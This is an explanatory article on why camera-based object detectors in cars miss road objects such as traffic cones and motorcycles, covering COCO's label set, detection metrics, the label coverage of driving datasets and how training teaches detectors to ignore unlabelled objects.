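# Road objects that camera-based detectors miss: gaps in training labels, motorcycles, traffic cones and driving safety

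## How a camera detector turns an image into a list of named objects

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class name such as "car", a rectangular box marking the object's place in the image, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars with cameras run detectors continuously to find vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles, and other software then decides whether to brake, steer or warn the driver. A detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them from a fixed list called the label set. An ordinary detector can report only the classes in its label set, so engineers call it a closed-vocabulary detector.

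The most important label set for public detectors comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues presented in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). COCO's 80 detection classes include motorcycle but not traffic cone (Roboflow, *Microsoft COCO Classes Reference List*).

Suppose a camera behind a windscreen photographs a street with a car ahead, a motorcycle next to it and a traffic cone at the edge of roadworks, and a detector trained on COCO processes the picture.

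### From pixels to boxes

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The software usually resizes the image before looking for objects. Ultralytics, the company behind many of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, gives a default size of 640 pixels in its tutorial *Predict on an Image* and suggests a larger size, such as 1,280, when a model misses small or distant objects. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide leaves a 20-pixel-wide cone less than 7 pixels wide.

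A neural network then converts the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers. Features in the early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in deeper layers respond to larger patterns such as wheels. The cone and the motorcycle both affect these numbers.

The detector uses the features to produce candidate boxes. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes three designs for doing this. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (Sali, Meribout and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-CNN, an early example, classified up to 2,000 regions per image and took 49 seconds, while its successor Faster R-CNN took 0.2 seconds. YOLO models skip the proposals, lay a grid over the image and predict boxes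 and classes together in one pass. DETR (short for "detection transformer") starts from a set of learned queries, each of which yields a box and a class.

Detectors of every design need to score each candidate box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which multiplies objectness by class probability to get a confidence score. Objectness is the estimated probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The detector also estimates a class probability for each class in its label set. In the original YOLO, the score also includes the overlap between the predicted box and the real object, so a badly placed box should score low even when its class is right (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Some later models drop objectness and use the class score alone.

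With illustrative numbers, the three objects in the street might score as follows.

| Object | Objectness | Highest class probability | Confidence | Result at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.95 | car, 0.96 | 0.91 | reported as a car |
| Motorcycle | 0.80 | motorcycle, 0.75 | 0.60 | reported as a motorcycle |
| Traffic cone | 0.20 | fire hydrant, 0.40 | 0.08 | discarded |

None of the detector's 80 classes is a traffic cone, so the cone's highest class probability must be for another class. Its objectness is also low, because training usually treats unlabelled objects as background. If its objectness had been 0.90, the cone would have scored 0.36 and been listed as a fire hydrant.

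The user can set the confidence threshold in the last column, which Ultralytics sets to 0.25 by default. At that setting, the detector finds one bus and four people in the company's sample photograph of a street. Its lowest confidence is 0.65, for a person cut off by the edge of the picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds a fifth person and a stop sign. A lower threshold can therefore recover a motorcycle that the detector almost reported, but it also produces more false reports, and no threshold will make the detector label a traffic cone as a traffic cone.

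Detectors often predict several boxes for the same object, so many finish with a step called non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the most confident box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. DETR models don't use this step, and neither does the newest YOLO generation covered in *YOLO26* (2026), which outputs one box per object directly.

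For the street image, the detector outputs a car with a score of 0.91 and a motorcycle with a score of 0.60, along with the pixel coordinates of each box. It outputs nothing for the cone, so the list does not distinguish that patch of road from an empty one.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The description so far applies to a COCO model used without further training. Developers who build a detector for a particular purpose normally start with a model that has already learned from a large general collection of images (pretraining), then continue its training on a smaller set of images from the intended setting, with that set's own labels (fine-tuning). The detector then produces scores for the classes in the new label set. If annotators drew boxes around traffic cones and labeled them in the new images, the fine-tuned detector can report cones. A model that could report motorcycles after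 pretraining will ordinarily stop reporting them if the driving dataset used for fine-tuning has no motorcycle class.

A model's COCO score is a weak guide to how well it will do after fine-tuning on other data. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on COCO and on a benchmark of 100 varied datasets, fine-tuning on each. The medium YOLOv8 model scored 47.3 out of 100 on COCO and the smallest scored 35.2, but their averages on the 100 datasets were 56.5 and 55.0. They conclude that recent closed-vocabulary designs are overfitted to COCO, meaning that developers have tuned them to its peculiarities.

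An open-vocabulary detector instead looks for whatever objects a text prompt names, including names absent from its box labels, so a user could type "traffic cone". These models do well on common categories such as cars and pedestrians, but Robinson and colleagues note that they still perform poorly on classes that were rare in their pretraining data.

The detectors used in cars on sale are mostly unknown. Sali and colleagues report that competition has kept manufacturers from disclosing their algorithms, and say only that Tesla "likely" uses a YOLO model among others. They also report that manufacturers have extended their training data to cope with unforeseen objects and bad weather. The lack of a traffic cone label in COCO therefore affects public detectors trained on it and any product that uses one unchanged, but it is not evidence that a given car cannot recognise a cone.

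### Overlap, precision, recall and average precision

Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew on the same images. They measure how well two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

If a motorcycle's true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. Under the usual rule, which Lin and colleagues also applied, a box with the right class name counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one passes. A shift of 40 pixels would lower the IoU to about 0.43, and the motorcycle would count as missed.

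Two further numbers summarise many such comparisons. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Say the test images contain five motorcycles and the detector returns four boxes named "motorcycle", with these confidence scores:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
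| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

If the detector keeps all four boxes, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 raises precision to 1.00 but lowers recall to 0.40. Sali and colleagues argue that recall should get more weight in driving because a car must not miss a pedestrian, though braking for objects that are not there is also dangerous.

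Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using the best precision available at each level of recall or any higher one. In the example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.40 and 0.75 from there to 0.60. The detector never reaches a recall above 0.60, so the rest of the range adds nothing to the area. AP is 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.55. COCO's main metric averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly placed boxes.

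Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If cars score 0.75 and motorcycles 0.55, and the label set has no other class, mAP is 0.65. Missing the traffic cone does not lower this score, because nobody drew a box around the cone and the scoring software does not count it as a missed object.

### Three causes of a miss

A detector can fail to report a motorcycle or a cone for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

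The class may be absent from the label set, as the traffic cone is from COCO. Traffic cones were not even among the 272 candidate categories from which Lin and colleagues chose, although wheelchairs, unicycles and jetpacks were. More photographs of streets will not help unless someone adds the class and draws the boxes.

A dataset may instead merge the class with another, or its annotators may label it inconsistently. A detector trained with motorcycles and bicycles as one class can place a perfect box around a motorcycle, but later software will have no way to distinguish it from a bicycle. Inconsistent labeling is harder to spot because the class name is on the list. If some annotators count a scooter as a motorcycle and others leave it unmarked, the detector is trained on contradictory examples. The COCO team had similar problems with ordinary objects. Its expert annotators often disagreed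 about whether an object was present in an image, and the team left street signs out of the 2014 release as "ambiguous and difficult to label".

A detector can also miss an object whose class is properly labelled in the training data, because the object is rare in that data, small in the image or hard to see. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, point out that driving datasets contain few of the events that matter most, such as pedestrians crossing in poor light or near-collisions. Even the highest-scoring model that Robinson and colleagues compared on COCO, which reached 60.1 overall, scored 76.2 on large objects but only 43.2 on small ones. A distant motorcycle is small in this sense, and so is a cone at almost any distance.

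Lowering the confidence threshold is a rough way to tell an absent class from a rare or small one. A distant motorcycle may then appear under its own name with a confidence of 0.15, while an absent class will not appear at any threshold. Identifying a merged class requires reading the dataset's labelling rules. These causes can combine, as when a dataset contains few motorcycles and labels half of them as something else.

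### Other sensors, and who is driving

Many vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. A camera records colour and fine detail, so it is well suited to reading signs and telling kinds of object apart, but it depends on light and does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser beams and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives the distance and shape of whatever the beams hit. It can return points from a traffic cone even if no label set includes cones. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Its resolution is lower than that of cameras and lidar (*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, 2025), so it is worse at identifying objects.

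Companies differ in how much they rely on cameras. Sali and colleagues describe Tesla's system as using only cameras, up to eight of them. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis, combines cameras with lidar and radar, and presents the latter two as a backup for when the cameras' view is limited.

The consequences of a miss also depend on who is responsible for the driving. The industry's standard scale, from SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Level 0 car gives only warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the system predicts an imminent collision. A Level 1 car supports the driver with steering or speed, and a Level 2 car with both at once. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the human is driving the whole time, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise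 constantly.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system, which performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system may still prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, does not rely on a person to take over, but it operates only under set conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. If the detector misses a cone in a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver can still steer around it. In a driverless taxi, the other sensors and the rest of the software have to make up for the miss.

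## Which road objects the common datasets label and which they leave out

To detect both motorcycles and traffic cones, a detector needs training images with labels for both. COCO has labels for motorcycles but not traffic cones, and other public datasets label different sets of objects.

General photo datasets differ widely in how many object classes they label. *V3Det* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 80 classes in COCO, 365 in Objects365, 600 in Open Images, 1,203 in LVIS (which relabels COCO's photographs) and 13,204 in its own dataset. Pascal VOC, an older benchmark that COCO built on, has 20.

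Datasets of street scenes usually have shorter lists of object classes. Seven are widely used. KITTI comes from drives around Karlsruhe in Germany, BDD100K from dashboard cameras in the United States, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. Waymo Open and Argoverse 2 come from self-driving test cars in American cities. Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas label every pixel of a street photograph by class instead of using boxes.

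In the table, "own" means the object has its own class, and "absent" means the dataset has no class for it. If annotators label the object under a broader class, the cell gives that class. The motorcycle count for COCO comes from a tally that the user thelcrysis posted on GitHub.

| Dataset | Motorcycle | Rider | Traffic cone | Barrier | Debris | Animals | Wheelchair or stroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
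| Pascal VOC | own | in "person" | absent | absent | absent | 6 classes | absent |
| COCO | own, about 8,700 | in "person" | absent | absent | absent | 10 classes | absent |
| LVIS | own | in "person" | own, as "cone" | absent | absent | many classes | own |
| Objects365 | own | in "person" | own | absent | absent | several classes | own |
| KITTI | absent | bicycle riders in "cyclist" | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
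| Cityscapes | own | own | absent | guard rails only | absent | in "dynamic" | in "dynamic" |
| BDD100K | own | own | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Waymo Open | in "vehicle" | in "vehicle" or "cyclist" | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| nuScenes | own | in the machine's box | own | own | own, not scored | own, not scored | own, not scored |
| Argoverse 2 | own | own | own | absent | absent | own | own |
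| Mapillary Vistas | own | own | own since version 2.0 | own | absent | own | in "wheeled slow" |

The table rows from KITTI down describe each project's main labels. Several projects have revised their lists or published extra labels since their first release, so a developer should check the labels in the exact release they use before relying on a table cell.

Nine of the eleven datasets have labels for motorcycles and five have labels for traffic cones. Even a dataset with few classes can include cones. *PSI* (2021), a dataset about how people interpret traffic situations, has only ten box classes, but they include "construction cone" and separate classes for riders and motorcycles. Its annotators drew 682,378 boxes over 79,837 video frames.

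A labeled class may still have few examples. The GitHub tally lists about 43,900 cars in COCO, or five for every motorcycle. BDD-Anomaly, a test set drawn from BDD100K, treats motorcycles and trains as anomalous objects, according to *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022). CODA's own collection of unusual road objects consists mostly of traffic facilities such as cones and barriers.

### How COCO got its 80 classes

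Lin and colleagues designed the COCO dataset around objects that a four-year-old could recognise, rather than for driving. They took names from the Pascal VOC classes, a selection of the 1,200 most frequently used words for visible things, and existing image databases, including SUN. They also asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see, indoors and outdoors.

This gave them 272 candidates. They scored each from 1 to 5 based on how common the object was, how useful it would be in applications and how much it differed from the other candidates. They favoured candidates with high scores but kept the groups, such as animals, vehicles and furniture, roughly equal in size. They also removed classes for which they expected trouble finding more than 5,000 examples. They kept every Pascal VOC class, including "motorbike", so that researchers could compare results across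 the two benchmarks. Deer were among the candidates but not among the final 91 classes.

COCO has few classes for street equipment because its classes were balanced across groups. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) reproduces these groups. The "outdoor" group consists of traffic lights, fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and benches. The vehicle group has eight classes, including airplanes and boats.

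COCO's list of object classes later shrank from 91 to 80 because the team did not draw outlines for eleven of them in the 2014 release. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous, while blenders and hair brushes were too rare. Annotators confused plates with bowls and desks with dining tables. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were hard to label. Of the eleven classes, only street signs are relevant to driving.

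Lin and colleagues don't explain why traffic cones were not among the candidate classes. Cones may have been too scarce. MIT CSAIL's *CONE TRAFFIC* page weakly supports this, since it lists only one example in the SUN database, on the cargo deck of a ferry. However, SUN's annotators may have entered other cones under different names. COCO also included some scarce classes, with nine of its 91 having fewer than 5,000 examples. The GitHub tally, which may cover only part of the dataset, lists 1,864 fire hydrants and 1,284 parking meters. A cone class of similar size could have been included if someone had proposed it.

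The way the team searched for photographs also led it away from the driver's view of the road. They searched Flickr, a website where amateurs share their pictures, for pairs of objects such as "dog + car", and for objects combined with one of 40 types of scene. The 40 included streets, parking lots and gas stations, but not motorways or construction sites.

### What an extra class costs

Each added class means more work on every image. COCO's workers first had to identify which classes appeared in a photograph, and asking 91 separate questions per photograph would have cost too much. The team sorted the classes into 11 groups, so that a worker who saw no animals could skip all the animal classes at once. Eight people checked each image. This stage took about 20,000 hours, and marking each object took another 10,000.

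Drawing outlines was slower still, at more than 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 80 seconds each. At that rate, outlining 5,000 traffic cones would take more than 110 hours. Going back through the photographs to find the cones would take even longer, because nobody had recorded which photographs contained them.

Annotators take longer on street scenes when they label every pixel. *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset with 20 classes, reports an average of about an hour and a half per image plus 20 minutes of checking, or roughly 13,400 hours for its 7,301 images. Annotators were told to mark anything doubtful as "unlabeled", which is quick and avoids wrong names but teaches a detector nothing about the object.

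Dataset makers can also label an object and then leave it out of the benchmark. If a class has only a dozen examples in the test images, one more hit or miss changes its score a lot. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, describe two general-purpose datasets that avoid this problem by scoring only the most frequent classes. ADE20K names about 3,000 kinds of object and region, but its benchmark for individual objects covers 100. Open Images scores 500 of its 600 classes.

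nuScenes does the same with road objects. Its annotators used 23 categories, and the detection benchmark reduces these to ten. Adults, children, police officers and construction workers all become "pedestrian". Cones and barriers keep their own classes, while animals, debris, wheelchairs and strollers drop out of the scoring. A team that trains only on the ten benchmark classes therefore ends up with a detector that can't report debris, even though the debris labels are there to download.

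### What merging costs

In Waymo Open, motorcycles share the label "vehicle" with cars, buses and trucks. A car's planning software can avoid a "vehicle" box without more detail, but the label leaves out information that would help predict how the vehicle will behave. Motorcycles can ride between lanes and stop faster than trucks, and their riders have no bodywork around them. Later software can't always infer the type from the size of the box, because a distant car and a nearby motorcycle can fill the same number of pixels.

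Merging classes also hides weak results on the rarer ones. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars but only 55% of motorcycles. With COCO's ratio of five cars to one motorcycle, recall for a merged "vehicle" class would be (5 × 0.95 + 0.55) / 6, or about 88%. With 50 cars to every motorcycle, it would be about 94%, less than one point below the recall for cars alone.

When a dataset groups several kinds of object into one class, a detector can be penalised for being more precise than the annotators. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a car labelled only as "vehicle". If the detector reports "car", ordinary scoring counts the answer as wrong. The same would happen to a detector that correctly reported "motorcycle" on a dataset with no such class. Developers who combine several datasets therefore have to translate between the class lists first, usually by using the broadest name.

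COCO, Cityscapes, BDD100K and *PSI* label a motorcycle and its rider as separate objects, so a motorcyclist in traffic gets two boxes. This is useful because a motorcycle without a rider is probably parked. But the software has to pair the boxes correctly and cope when the detector finds only one. If it finds only the rider, the result looks like a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h. nuScenes avoids the pairing problem by drawing one box around both and recording separately whether the motorcycle has a rider.

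The "rider" class can be very broad. In *InfraParis* it covers people on bicycles, motorbikes, scooters, skateboards, horses and rollerblades, people in wheelchairs, and the drivers of road-cleaning vehicles and open-top cars. They have little in common beyond being visible while using some means of transport. If a detector misses the motorcycle, the label "rider" doesn't indicate whether the person is likely to travel at walking pace or at motorway speed.

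### The same photographs with a longer list

COCO has no label for traffic cones, and this matters more if its photographs contain them. LVIS offers a partial check, because Gupta and colleagues had people relabel COCO's images without a list of categories fixed in advance.

On each visit to an image, an annotator marked an object of a kind not yet marked there, or skipped the image if nothing new was left. After three skips, the image was finished. Annotators marked the obvious objects first and the inconspicuous ones later. The team ran the process twice and kept a class for an image only if it turned up both times, so at least two people had to agree on the name. Other annotators then marked all other examples of that class in the image.

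The resulting list includes "cone", which appears among the class names in the documentation of MMDetection, a software library for detectors. Annotators therefore found cones in photographs where COCO's labels have none. The name does not specify traffic cones, although they are the most likely kind in a street scene.

The number of cones in LVIS images is harder to establish because the dataset's labels are incomplete by design. For each class, annotators tried to mark every example in one set of images and confirmed that another set contained none. Whether the remaining images contain that class is unknown, so a photograph with no cone label may still show cones that nobody was asked to mark.

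For any one class, the team also capped the first set at 1% of the dataset, or about 1,640 of the planned 164,000 images. The rarest classes have between one and ten training images, according to Ultralytics' *LVIS Dataset* page. A count of cone labels in LVIS would therefore give only a minimum for the number of cones in COCO's photographs, and the total could be much higher.

The scoring allows for these gaps by ignoring any cone a detector reports in an image whose status is unknown. Even in the first set, annotators marked every example in only 91% of cases, in large part because some scenes were crowded. In the other 9%, the scoring ignores apparent false alarms but still penalizes the detector for missing labeled objects. COCO is much simpler to use, because its annotators looked for all 80 classes in every image. LVIS annotators did not, which made it practical to cover more than 1,000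 classes.

*CAR* (2021), short for Cityscapes Attributes Recognition, extends the Cityscapes list in a similar way. It has a group of "movable objects" that includes traffic cones, debris and barriers, and an animal class with labels for whether the animal is on the ground and whether it is moving.

Objects365 has separate classes for "Traffic cone" and "Motorcycle", according to Hugging Face's *object365 id2label* file. Its cone labels make it a more suitable starting point than COCO for a road detector, but its photographs, like COCO's, come from general scenes, so developers would still need images taken from a car.

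### Vehicles that are common elsewhere

Label lists also reflect where the images came from. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the recording locations of several driving datasets. KITTI's hour and a half of driving all took place in Karlsruhe. Waymo's perception dataset covers three American cities, and the Zenseact Open Dataset covers 14 European countries. Of the earlier datasets in the comparison, only nuScenes has a named location in Asia (Singapore). Annotators labelling images from these places would seldom have needed a label for auto-rickshaws.

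In *ANNA*, Kamal, Fariha and colleagues (2024) tested how well such a list works for traffic in Bangladesh. They filmed streets in Dhaka and elsewhere with smartphones and selected 1,800 images. Their labels include four vehicles that COCO lacks: rickshaws, rickshaw vans, easy bikes (battery-powered three-wheelers) and CNGs (auto-rickshaws named after the compressed natural gas they run on). They compared a model trained on COCO with one trained on their own images. The scores are average precision in percent.

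| Class | Trained on COCO | Trained on ANNA |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.26 | 90.73 |
| Car | 95.05 | 96.05 |
| Bus | 82.25 | 87.70 |
| Motorbike | 89.50 | 95.59 |
| Bicycle | 82.34 | 93.20 |
| Rickshaw | 0.00 | 96.92 |
| CNG | 0.00 | 95.40 |
| Easy bike | 0.00 | 97.95 |
| Rickshaw van | 0.00 | 91.11 |

The mean is 49.0 for the COCO model and 93.9 for the other. Nearly all of that difference comes from the four classes on which the COCO model scores zero. On the five classes that both models can detect, the means are 88.3 and 92.7, though the COCO model is slightly better at finding people.

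The zeros follow from the label list and don't show what the COCO model reported instead. It may have reported some CNGs as cars, which would at least alert the planning software to an object, or it may have reported nothing. The ANNA model's high scores also call for some caution, because its training and test images came from the same small collection of streets.

Some newer datasets still have some of these gaps. *PAVE* contains more than 140 hours of driving in seven Chinese and American cities. Its annotators drew boxes around pedestrians, vehicles, motorcycles, traffic lights and traffic signs. Unlike KITTI and Waymo Open, it gives motorcycles their own class, but it has none for cones, barriers or animals. Anyone studying those needs specialised datasets, such as ROADWork and WorkIng for road works.

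### What manufacturers disclose

All of these are research datasets, and a carmaker can use a completely different list of objects. Sali and colleagues write that companies keep their algorithms, firmware and sometimes even hardware details secret. They regard this as a loss for research, because commercial systems are tested at length on many kinds of road, while academic work mostly relies on existing datasets that cover limited situations. They suspect that, as a result, thousands of academic papers never influence a finished product.

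Company researchers occasionally mention their private data. Several of the *CODA* researchers worked at Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers. To find unusual objects, they first filtered out ordinary ones with a detector trained on a private dataset of millions of scenes, which they describe as similar to ONCE, a public collection from Chinese cities. The private dataset is far larger than *CODA* itself, which has 1,500 scenes, but their description doesn't list the labels used for any car on sale.

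Recording a production car from the outside doesn't reveal which kinds of object its software recognises either. Li, Wang and colleagues gathered their data with cars including the Tesla Model Y, NIO ET7 and XPeng P7+, often while the cars' own systems were steering. But the researchers fitted their own cameras, and their own annotators chose and drew the boxes. To keep the data confidential, the researchers also replaced the model names with letters in their driving statistics. The recordings show how each car moved, but a car that slows near a row of cones may have recognised them as cones, detected an unnamed obstacle or simply followed the vehicle ahead.

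## How training teaches a detector to ignore unlabelled objects

Suppose a training photograph shows a car and a traffic cone, but the annotators drew a box around only the car because cones were not in their label set. The training software treats everything outside the annotated boxes as background, so the photograph trains the detector not to report the cone. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, trace this to the loss, the formula that measures how wrong an output is. The standard loss cannot mark a region as unknown, so it counts any unlabelled region as containing no object.

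### One training step on a traffic cone

During training, the software compares the detector's candidate boxes with the annotations. Under one common rule, a candidate is a positive example if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7. A candidate that fits the unlabelled cone perfectly has an IoU of zero with the labelled car some metres away, so it becomes a negative example, like a patch of bare tarmac.

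For each candidate box, the detector computes a number z, the logit, and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) that the box holds an object. The binary cross-entropy loss for a negative example is −ln(1 − p). If the cone has p = 0.3, its loss is −ln(0.7) = 0.357, about 35 times the loss of 0.010 for tarmac with p = 0.01.

Training then changes the detector in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss changes with p at a rate of 1 / (1 − p), and p changes with the logit z at a rate of p(1 − p). The product of these rates is p, the gradient of the loss with respect to z, so the more strongly the detector responds to the cone, the harder each step pushes that response down.

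As a simplified example, let each step lower z by 0.1 × p. The first step takes p from 0.300 to 0.294. About nine steps bring it below the default reporting threshold of 0.25, and about 80 bring it to 0.1. Reaching 0.01 takes about 1,000 steps, because each step gets smaller as p falls.

Real training adjusts weights that the detector uses on every image, so lowering the score of one unlabelled cone also lowers the scores of others. If the last layer computes z = w·x from its weights w and the candidate's features x, the gradient for the weights is px. A step of size η then changes the logit of any other candidate, with features x′, by −ηp(x·x′). Two cones have similar features, so x·x′ is large and the second cone's score falls. The reductions from thousands of unlabelled cones in different photographs add up.

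The gradient for a labelled object, which is a positive example, is p − 1. This is negative, so training raises the logit. If a share q of the candidates with a certain appearance have labels, the average gradient is q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q, and the score p settles at q. If a tenth of the car labels were missing, car scores would settle at about 0.9, which does little harm. In a dataset with no cone labels, cone scores fall towards zero, unless the cones look like something that is labelled, such as a fire hydrant.

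Yang and colleagues withheld 10% of the annotations in Pascal VOC at random and checked whether the detector found those objects just before and just after it trained on the images containing them. The detection rate dipped after each of these training steps, then recovered as the detector learned from labelled objects of the same class elsewhere. In one image where only a sofa had a label, the detector repeatedly found and lost two monitors and a chair. Detection of a class with no labels dips in the same way, but there are no labelled examples of that class to help it recover.

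### How detector designs differ

A two-stage detector filters out an unlabelled cone at both stages. *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) describes how Faster R-CNN is trained. The first stage learns to score how likely a box is to contain an object, using 256 sampled candidates per image, half of them negative. The second stage learns to classify from 512 boxes, three quarters of them negative, and can assign each box to a named class or to background. The probabilities of all these classes sum to 1. If the cone gets 0.7 for background, the loss is 0.357, and the training step raises the background score and lowers all the others.

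The detector can still report a cone if the cone passes the first stage and a named class scores higher than background in the second. Bunel and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO on images from CODA, whose unusual road objects include cones and debris. The detector classified 2,663 of these objects as a known class, such as car. Its recall for reporting them as unfamiliar was 0.01, or 0.04 when the researchers also searched the boxes it had classed as background. They then retrained the first stage to predict how well a box fits an object instead of whether an object is there, and recall rose to 0.10.

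One-stage detectors with an objectness score, such as YOLOv5 and YOLOX, usually train their class outputs only on boxes that match an annotation. An unlabelled cone therefore trains the detector to give cones a lower objectness score, but doesn't train the class outputs to distinguish cones from fire hydrants. If a cone still gets a high objectness score, the detector can label it a fire hydrant.

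If a one-stage detector has no objectness score, training pushes every class output towards zero at the cone. Of the six detectors that Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, only Faster R-CNN predicts background explicitly. For the other five, they calculated a background probability by multiplying the probabilities that each class is absent. A cone that scores 0.3 as a fire hydrant and almost zero for every other class would have a background probability of about 0.7. These models don't compare the fire hydrant score with a background score, so 0.3 is enough to pass a threshold of 0.25.

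Many one-stage detectors also use focal loss to stop the many easy background patches from dominating training. It usually multiplies the loss on a negative example by p², where p is the predicted probability that the object is present. An unlabelled cone at p = 0.6 has about nine times the loss of a background patch at p = 0.1 under ordinary cross-entropy, but more than 300 times under focal loss. The detector therefore learns most from the confident detections that training treats as errors, including real objects that nobody labelled.

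During training, DETR-type models match each annotated object to one query. The original DETR trains every unmatched query to predict "no object", including one whose predicted box covers an unlabelled cone. Some later models have no "no object" output. RT-DETR, one of Penquitt and colleagues' six detectors, instead uses low scores for all classes to indicate that there is no object.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happens to unlabelled objects in a related design, which starts from random boxes and refines each one with a query. They trained it on 20 COCO classes and tested it on 15,704 objects from other classes. The model could output only the 20 classes it was trained on. It placed a box on 67.3% of the test objects, and for trucks the highest-scoring label was "car" in 66% of cases. The highest-scoring label can still have a low score, so many of these boxes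 would fall below a reporting threshold.

Zhang and colleagues then added a "not known" output and trained it on all leftover queries, which included both background and unlabelled objects. Almost none of the unlabelled objects now got a known label, but the model still found only 0.52% of them. It kept the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and patches of real background filled those places because their median "not known" score was 0.84, against 0.69 for the unlabelled objects. When the researchers reversed the ranking, the same set of predicted boxes covered 37.6% of the objects, which shows that the model had located many of them but discarded their boxes.

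### Ignore regions

Annotators can keep a detector from learning that an unlabelled object is background, without naming the object, by marking the area to be ignored. One box can cover a whole row of cones. In KITTI, annotators drew "DontCare" boxes around areas where they had left objects unlabelled, for example because the objects were too far away. Training software can set the loss to zero for candidates in such a box. Their gradient is then also zero, so a cone with p = 0.3 stays at 0.3.

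Ignore regions work only if the training software uses their boxes. If a script drops the boxes when converting KITTI to another format, training treats every object inside them as background. Ignore regions also provide no positive examples, so they can preserve a detector's weak response to cones but can't teach it a cone class.

Datasets can leave many objects unlabelled even in the classes they cover. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by having people relabel four datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. KITTI's original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects in its classes, counting those in DontCare areas. Relabelling COCO's 5,000 validation images raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, partly because the annotators separated groups that had shared one box. Most of the added objects were small, hidden or tightly packed.

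Detectors trained on the original KITTI labels scored far worse when tested against a fuller set of labels. RT-DETR's AP fell from 78.5 to 27.3 and YOLOv8's from 74.7 to 26.7. The AP of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary model, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects missing from the original labels. The detectors trained on KITTI had learned both the classes and the annotators' habits of skipping certain objects.

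Researchers have also tried to create ignore regions automatically. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) removes pixels from the classification loss if they lie outside every annotated box but have a high objectness score. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) pastes labelled objects onto backgrounds enlarged from small patches of the image, which are unlikely to contain an unlabelled object. Yang and colleagues instead changed the loss so that it treats unlabelled regions as a mixture of objects and background. On 50 common classes from Open Images, the change raised mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 33.6 to 36.6.

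Training a detector to treat unlabelled objects as background does not always do much harm to its detection of the classes it was already trained on. *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) compared leaving unidentified objects out of training with allowing them as negatives, and found that allowing them introduced few errors in practice. That test covered known categories, where labelled examples counteract the mistaken negatives, so it is weaker evidence about cones in a dataset that never labels them.

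### Classes with labels but few examples

Even when motorcycles are labelled, a detector can misclassify them if negative examples, such as cars, far outnumber positive ones. A blurred shape in the distance could be a car or a motorcycle. If five in six such shapes are cars, which is about the ratio in COCO as a whole, the motorcycle score settles near 1/6, or 0.17, and the car score near 0.83. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector reports every shape as a car, including the motorcycles, even though both scores are accurate as probabilities. A closer view reveals features that distinguish the two, so a motorcycle's score can approach 1.

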